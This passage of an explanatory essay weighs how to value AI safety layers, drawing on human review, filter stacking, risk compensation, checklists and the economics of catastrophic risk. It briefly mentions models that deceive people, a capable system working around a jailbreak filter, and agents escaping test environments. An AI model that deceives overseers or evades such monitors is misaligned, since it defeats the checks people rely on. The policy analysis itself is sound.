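People who review AI decisions also get more cases than they can properly check. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 software-flagged claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the software sped up payment for routine procedures. A reviewer can't read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the human check adds almost nothing beyond formal approval.

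In 2022, the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Drawing on experiments, he concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. Reviewers defer to bad advice, overrule good advice, and often fail to notice when an algorithm is wrong. Green argues that such policies can do harm because they make a flawed algorithm look acceptable and let its makers blame the reviewer. He would require agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it.

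A guardrail's measured miss rate can also depend on how well human reviewers work. One of the AI judges in Yang's study sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person instead of blocking them. Its miss rate is 1.4 per cent if that person stops all 47 and 9.8 per cent if the person approves them all.

Airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to measure how many the screeners catch and to give them something to find. A company could similarly plant known errors among the AI decisions its staff review. The planted errors would take staff time, but without them the company may not know whether its staff are reading the decisions.

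### Feeling protected

In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman claimed that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths. The government had required seat belts, padded dashboards and steering columns that collapse in a crash since the late 1960s. Peltzman used trends from before the rules to predict how many people would have died without them, and the actual number was about the same. He argued that drivers who felt safer drove more dangerously, an effect researchers call risk compensation. In his account, the rules saved some people in cars but led to more pedestrian deaths.

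Later studies of seat belts mostly contradict Peltzman. In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states that had introduced seat-belt laws at different times. Greater belt use reduced deaths among people in cars and had no significant effect on deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. Their comparison is stronger than his, because his prediction depended on old trends continuing.

Drivers do seem to compensate for some safety devices. In Munich, researchers compared taxis with and without anti-lock brakes, which let a driver steer while braking hard. The taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as the others, and observers found that their drivers took more risks. Drivers can notice better brakes every day, whereas a seat belt makes no difference until a crash. The evidence suggests that people compensate most for protection that they notice and that helps them do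 something they already want to do, such as drive faster.

Organisations, too, can take more risks when they have extra protection. NASA knew that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets, but each seal had a backup. According to Downer, that backup helps to explain why managers went ahead with the 1986 launch of *Challenger*, which killed seven astronauts.

An AI company could make the same mistake with its filters. Suppose it adds filter B and, feeling safer, loosens filter A to reduce complaints about refusals. A now catches eight of every ten harmful requests instead of nine. If B catches 20 per cent of the requests A misses, 1.6 of every ten get through, compared with one when A worked alone, so adding B has made the service less safe. If B catches more than half of the requests A misses, the service is safer than before.

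Taking more risk can be reasonable. A filter may allow a company to release a useful model it would otherwise have withheld, much as good brakes allow a train to run faster. The company then gets some of the filter's benefit as a better product and the rest as fewer failures. But if the filter is weaker than the company believes, the company takes more risk than it intended.

### A checklist that worked in eight hospitals

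The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. Alex Haynes and colleagues tested it in eight hospitals around the world and published the results in 2009. Deaths fell from 1.5 per cent of about 3,700 patients before the checklist to 0.8 per cent of about 4,000 afterwards. Major complications fell from 11 to 7 per cent.

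In 2010, Ontario began requiring its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. In a 2014 study, David Urbach and colleagues compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted the checklist.

| | Eight hospitals, 2009 | Ontario, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths before | 1.5% | 0.71% |
| Deaths after | 0.8% | 0.65% |
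| Could chance explain the fall in deaths? | Very unlikely | Quite possibly |

Both studies compared results before and after hospitals adopted the checklist, and neither had a comparison group of hospitals without it. The eight hospitals had volunteered, local teams introduced the checklist with training, and staff knew that researchers were watching. In Ontario, hospitals had to report their use of the checklist but received much less help. They reported very high use, but a nurse can tick every box without anyone in the room stopping to listen. Ontario's patients were also less likely to die before the checklist was introduced, which left less room for improvement.

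A Norwegian trial supports the view that how a hospital introduces the checklist matters. Arvid Haugen and colleagues introduced it, with training, to surgical departments at two hospitals in random order. They reported in 2015 that complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. Deaths fell too, but not by enough to rule out chance.

The checklist may still have saved lives in Ontario. If the fall in deaths was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months. Assuming the checklist takes two minutes and operating-room time costs $40 a minute, using it in the 106,370 later operations cost about $8.5 million. Preventing one death, valued at $14.2 million, would have justified that cost. A cheap layer can be worth keeping even when its effect is too small to detect.

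A checklist makes a system less safe when people tick its boxes instead of taking other precautions. A checklist that nobody follows can reassure outsiders without preventing anything, as can a company board without power. An AI law that judges compliance by the number of completed risk assessments could have the same effect, so an inspector would learn more by watching a few reviews than by counting forms.

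### When a further layer helps

A further layer is most useful if it catches what the existing ones miss, which its accuracy when tested alone doesn't reliably predict. When Yang added rules on cloud services to the pattern filter, the filter alone missed 20 per cent fewer failures. But every three-judge panel it was paired with already caught those extra cases, so the new rules added nothing to the combination. The original filter caught more of the failures the panels missed than a fourth judge did, about four times as many if sending an action to a person counts as a miss and one and a half times as many if it counts as a catch.

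A new layer must also be safe when it acts by mistake, or people must be able to quickly undo what it did. If it sends cases to staff, they need enough time to examine each one. The company should keep its older layers as strict as before until tests show that the new one can make up for relaxing them.

Even then, improving an existing layer may be a better use of the money. In the filter example, spending the $1,800 a day on raising filter A's catch rate from 90 to 95 per cent would stop one extra harmful request every two days, compared with one every five days for a second filter with the same blind spots.

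## How should a small chance of catastrophe enter the sum?

An operator may be able to learn from its own records whether a harmful request does $1,000 of damage, but no one has records of an AI disaster that killed millions of people or wrecked the world economy. The possibility of such a disaster can still determine the result of the calculation, because a tiny reduction in its probability may be worth more than preventing all the ordinary failures.

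A safeguard that costs C is worth buying if it lowers the probability of a loss L by at least C ÷ L. Suppose a set of safeguards costs $10 billion and the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year. The safeguards break even if they lower the probability by $10 billion ÷ $100 trillion = 0.0001, or 0.01 percentage points, for example from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent.

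Nobody can measure a change in probability this small. A trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting it would need about 15 million Earths with the safeguards and another 15 million without. The answer therefore depends on someone's guess. If the safeguards lower the probability by 0.1 percentage points, they are worth $100 billion, ten times their cost. If they lower it by 0.001 points, they are worth a tenth of their cost. Even for the small Active Site trial, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of five.

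The size of the loss also depends partly on the analyst's choices. If the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people on Earth and each death were valued at $14.2 million, the loss would be about $114,000 trillion, and the break-even probability would fall to one in 11 million.

### Weitzman's argument about fat tails

A distribution of losses has a fat tail if the probability of extreme losses falls slowly as they get larger. In the invented figures below, each tenfold increase in loss cuts the probability a hundredfold in the thin tail but only fivefold in the fat one.

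| Loss | Probability, thin tail | Adds to expected loss | Probability, fat tail | Adds to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% | $10 million | 1% | $10 million |
| $10 billion | 0.01% | $1 million | 0.2% | $20 million |
| $100 billion | 0.0001% | $100,000 | 0.04% | $40 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.000001% | $10,000 | 0.008% | $80 million |

An analyst who ignores losses over $1 billion misses only a tenth of the expected loss if the tail is thin. With the fat tail, each row adds more than all the rows above it combined, so the total depends on the largest loss the analyst includes.

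Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that a small chance of catastrophe can dominate an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. His argument, which Nordhaus and others call the "dismal theorem", has four premises.

1. Extreme outcomes are rare, so past experience says little about how widely outcomes can vary.
2. An analyst who doesn't know the spread has to average over many possible spreads, including very wide ones. This turns a thin-tailed bell curve into a fat-tailed distribution, however much (finite) data the analyst has.
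3. The possible damage has no known limit, so consumption (what people have to live on) could fall almost to zero.
4. The poorer people are, the more an extra dollar is worth to them, and this value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

In Weitzman's model, the value today of one guaranteed unit of future consumption is proportional to the average of C^(−η), where C is future consumption relative to today's and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2 and consumption falls to 1 per cent of today's level, an extra unit is worth 10,000 times as much as it is now. With a fat tail, the value of an extra unit grows faster than the probability shrinks as outcomes get worse, so the average is infinite. Taken literally, the model implies that society should give up almost anything today to guarantee some consumption in the future.

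Weitzman did not take the infinity literally. He capped the loss with a figure similar to the value of a statistical life, but for civilisation as a whole. The result then depends heavily on that cap, which nobody knows. He also concluded, against many people's instincts, that a vaguer probability of disaster is, other things being equal, a reason to take the disaster more seriously.

*Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) shows how much the estimated chance of a catastrophe can depend on the choice of probability curve. It fits a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed curve to the same estimates of how much the planet warms if carbon dioxide doubles. Both curves give a 15 per cent chance of at least 4.5°C of warming. The fat-tailed curve gives a 1.4 per cent chance of at least 10°C, while the thin-tailed curve gives a chance of less than one in a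 million.

### When the argument fails

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the infinite result holds only under special conditions. One is the fourth premise, that losing everything is infinitely bad. If it were, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of impact. But societies accept tiny risks when preventing them would be ruinous, which suggests that they treat the loss as very large but finite.

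The theorem also requires a fat enough tail. In Nordhaus's simplified version, it holds only if risk aversion is greater than 1 + k, where a higher k means that probability falls faster as losses get larger. He estimated k from falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and most of his estimates were between 2.3 and 4.5. If k is 3, risk aversion would have to exceed 4, which he considered higher than people normally show. But these were national disasters, during which other countries could still trade and send aid, so they are poor evidence about a disaster that affects every country.

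His most useful objection for safety layers is that the theorem doesn't include any policy for reducing the risk. Even an enormous risk is irrelevant to a decision if none of the options would reduce it. If no available policy could stop the worst asteroids, they should not affect how much to spend on asteroid defence. Similarly, the possibility that AI is very dangerous isn't enough to justify buying an AI filter, because the filter would also have to reduce that danger.

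The two economists partly agree. Weitzman called his choice of mathematics "somewhat arbitrary", and Nordhaus accepted that extreme events can strongly affect the best policy. Nordhaus listed "robotic enslavement" among the possibilities that justify attention to such events.

### How much risk is worth taking?

In a 2024 paper, the economist Charles Jones applied the value of a statistical life to human extinction, asking what one-off risk of killing everyone would be worth taking if AI raised economic growth to 10 per cent a year. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises his conclusion that the risk is worth taking only if people keep benefiting greatly from extra wealth or expect to live much longer.

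A simplified version with assumed numbers shows why. Suppose people have a 2 per cent chance of dying each year and value a year of life at five times what they now consume in a year. AI would raise growth from 2 to 10 per cent, but only after a one-time risk that it kills everyone. The table gives the highest risk they should accept.

| How much people gain from extra income | Faster growth only | Faster growth and doubled life expectancy |
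|---|---|---|
| Every doubling of income adds the same benefit | 40% | 80% |
| Each doubling adds half as much as the last | 6% | 53% |

People who already live comfortably may gain little from being much richer, but they gain a great deal from living twice as long. The acceptable risk of catastrophe therefore depends less on economic growth than on whether AI cures diseases.

Other models put the acceptable risk far lower. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, assumes that AI would raise growth to 30 per cent a year. In its main scenario, society should develop the technology only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28 per cent. That is about a twentieth of the lowest figure in the table, although the assumed growth is three times as fast. Such models can show which assumptions matter, but they can't settle what risk is acceptable.

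### How much is worth paying to reduce the risk?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will be developed anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer. In his main case, there is a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. He values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations.

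In the model, the best amount to spend is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. Giving some weight to future people raises this to 29.5 per cent. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, it falls to 5.9 per cent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1 per cent, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

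These results look too high by the paper's own figures. Jones puts GDP at about $85,000 per person, so spending 15.8 per cent of it each year for ten years costs each person about $134,000. In return, the risk falls from 1 to 0.67 per cent, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million per life. He appears to have counted one year of spending instead of ten. If all ten are counted, the risk must be ten times as high to justify the same spending.

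| Risk of extinction without spending | Best yearly spending in Jones's paper | Best yearly spending with all ten years counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | Nothing |
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP | Nothing |
| 2% | 23.2% of GDP | Nothing |
| 5% | Not given | 8.3% of GDP |
| 10% | Not given | 15.8% of GDP |

Large spending is then justified only if the risk is above about 2.4 per cent or can be reduced more cheaply. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. If they are right, even the corrected figures are huge. But no data support the assumption about how much risk spending a year's output would remove, and the result depends on that assumption as much as on the size of the risk.

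### What does a year's delay cost?

Delaying a technology delays its benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay leads to 6 million more deaths. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, so the delay would save as many lives as it loses if it lowered the chance of extinction by 6 million ÷ 8 billion, or 0.075 percentage points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the reduction would have to be 0.375 points. This calculation leaves out future generations, which would strengthen the case for delay, and slower economic growth, which would weaken it.

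Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but also that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study the problem directly. He gives no figure for how much the risk would fall.

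The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more willing to accept danger. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers only people alive today and compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in this case ordinary ageing and disease. If someone with 40 years left could live for 1,000 years after a successful transition, they would have 100 expected years even with a 90 per cent chance of immediate death. His models also include refinements such as gradual progress in safety, and he still finds that high risks are often worth accepting.

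Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes his view that it is often best to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. Suppose the risk at that point is 10 per cent, and successive years of safety work would cut it to 7, 5.5 and 5 per cent. During each year of waiting, about 0.75 per cent of the population die of other causes. The first two years are worth the wait because the risk falls by 3 points and then by 1.5. The third is not worth it because the risk falls by only 0.5 points, which is less than the share of people who die that year.

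In the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he posted online, Bostrom warns that the paper leaves out the goal of protecting humanity's long-term future. That omission matters a great deal because a delay deprives some people now alive of their chance of a longer life, but extinction also prevents all later human lives.

### The value of learning first

Economists use the term option value for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. It is greatest when one choice is irreversible and the other isn't. A company that delays a model can still release it next year, but no one can undo a catastrophe caused by releasing it now. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who showed that it can be best to delay a transformative technology if the harm it might do is irreversible.

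Suppose a new system has a 5 per cent chance of being unsafe. Waiting a year would cost $0.5 trillion and allow a test that shows for certain whether the system is safe.

| Trillions of dollars | If the system is safe | If it is unsafe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | +10 | −100 | +4.5 |
| Wait, test, and release only if safe | +9.5 | −0.5 | +9.0 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

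Releasing the system now has a positive expected value, but waiting a year for the test has twice that value. Waiting still breaks even if the test would catch only one unsafe system in ten. It is a pure loss if nobody learns anything during the year.

People disagree about how long learning would take. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years. He thinks a slowdown that long would need an international agreement, because the American lead over China is much shorter. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. If Lifland is right about the time needed, a one-year delay might add little safety by itself.

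Delay can also prolong danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue that humanity may be in a period when it can destroy itself but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could shorten that period. Their argument depends on people using the extra wealth for safety, and it is weaker if the new technology is the main source of danger.

### The sceptics' case

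Sceptics object first that the probabilities are invented. An insurer that expects 1 per cent of houses to burn down can check its forecast against thousands of houses, but nobody can check a 1 per cent chance that AI will destroy civilisation in that way. Multiplying that guess by a loss of $100 trillion gives an expected loss of $1 trillion, which looks exact but is no more reliable than the guess. An analyst who wants a particular policy can nearly always choose a probability that supports it.

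The second objection is that this reasoning can justify any expense. If the loss is large enough, even a one in a billion chance of preventing it outweighs spending on hospitals and schools. Shulman and Thornley accept a version of this objection in *Longtermism's Limited Role*. They say an argument based on the value of all future generations would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now, so democratic governments cannot use it. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

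A safeguard can also slightly raise the chance of catastrophe, and the sum should include that too. Suppose a testing rule lowers the chance by 0.02 percentage points by catching dangerous models, but raises it by 0.015 points by helping a careless foreign rival take the lead. The net fall is 0.005 points, half of what the $10 billion safeguards need to break even. Nobody can measure either effect, but an analyst who included only the first would approve the rule.

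A layer's effect on ordinary failures may not predict its effect on a catastrophe. A filter that catches 95 per cent of known jailbreaks might miss every action of a system that understands the filter and works around it. The $10 billion also has other uses. If each life is valued at $14.2 million, spending the money on known dangers would be worthwhile if it saved 704 people.

The first objection is correct about precision, but it doesn't show that the risk is negligible. Leaving the catastrophe out of the sum treats its probability as zero, which is also a guess and probably a worse one. The second objection applies more to claims about a single layer, which may change the total risk by a tiny and unknown amount, than to claims about the overall risk from AI, which many researchers put at several per cent rather than one in a billion.

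The third objection is the hardest to answer. It is a reason to favour layers of protection that also pay for themselves by preventing ordinary failures, because their value doesn't depend on the catastrophe, and to fund tests of whether safeguards work against more capable systems.

### Alternatives to a single sum

A regulator can set a limit on risk and require companies to stay below it whatever the cost. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, generally treats a one in 10,000 yearly chance of death as the highest risk that an industry may impose on a member of the public. A limit removes the need to price a catastrophe, but someone still has to choose the limit and show that a system meets it. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails in fewer than one run in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 runs without a failure, and those runs cover only the situations the testers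 thought of.

A limit on each company's risk can also allow a high total risk. If five developers each run a one in 1,000 yearly risk of a global catastrophe, the chance of at least one over 20 years is about 10 per cent. A regulator would have to limit the total risk and divide it among the companies.

Another approach is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This requires no probabilities, but it can lead to strange choices. In the testing example, the worst result of waiting is a loss of $0.5 trillion and the worst result of never releasing the system is zero. Anyone following the rule would therefore never release the system, rather than pay for a test that would probably lead to $10 trillion of benefits. The rule also provides no way to choose between two options if both could end in extinction, as when stopping one developer lets a more dangerous one take its place.

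A gentler version minimises regret, which is the gap between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded. Releasing now risks a regret of $100 trillion, and never releasing risks $10 trillion. Waiting for the test risks only $0.5 trillion, so it is the best choice under this rule. The result still depends on which outcomes the analyst includes.

Legislators can instead make developers liable for the harm they cause and let each company decide how much to spend on safeguards. This works well for losses that a company can pay, but nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Even if people survived, a developer worth $500 billion could not pay for a $100 trillion catastrophe, so it has reason to care about only the first $500 billion. For that company, $10 billion of safeguards must lower the probability by two percentage points to break even, 200 times the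 reduction that society needs.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident could easily have become a catastrophe too large to compensate. The developer would then pay for some of the risk of catastrophe while it still could. Judges and juries, rather than regulators, would have to make a rough estimate of how likely the catastrophe had been.

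Compulsory insurance would make a company pay for risk before anything goes wrong, and an insurer could charge companies with better safeguards less. But insurers need data to set prices, and one AI failure could hit thousands of customers at once. Such cover can also fall far short of the damage. American nuclear reactor owners have insurance and a shared fund worth roughly $16 billion in total, about 8 per cent of what the Fukushima accident may cost.

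An insurer could still charge for smaller failures, such as agents escaping from their test environments, that may have the same causes as larger ones. That would give developers a reason to fix those causes early, but it would do nothing about a catastrophe that came without smaller failures first.
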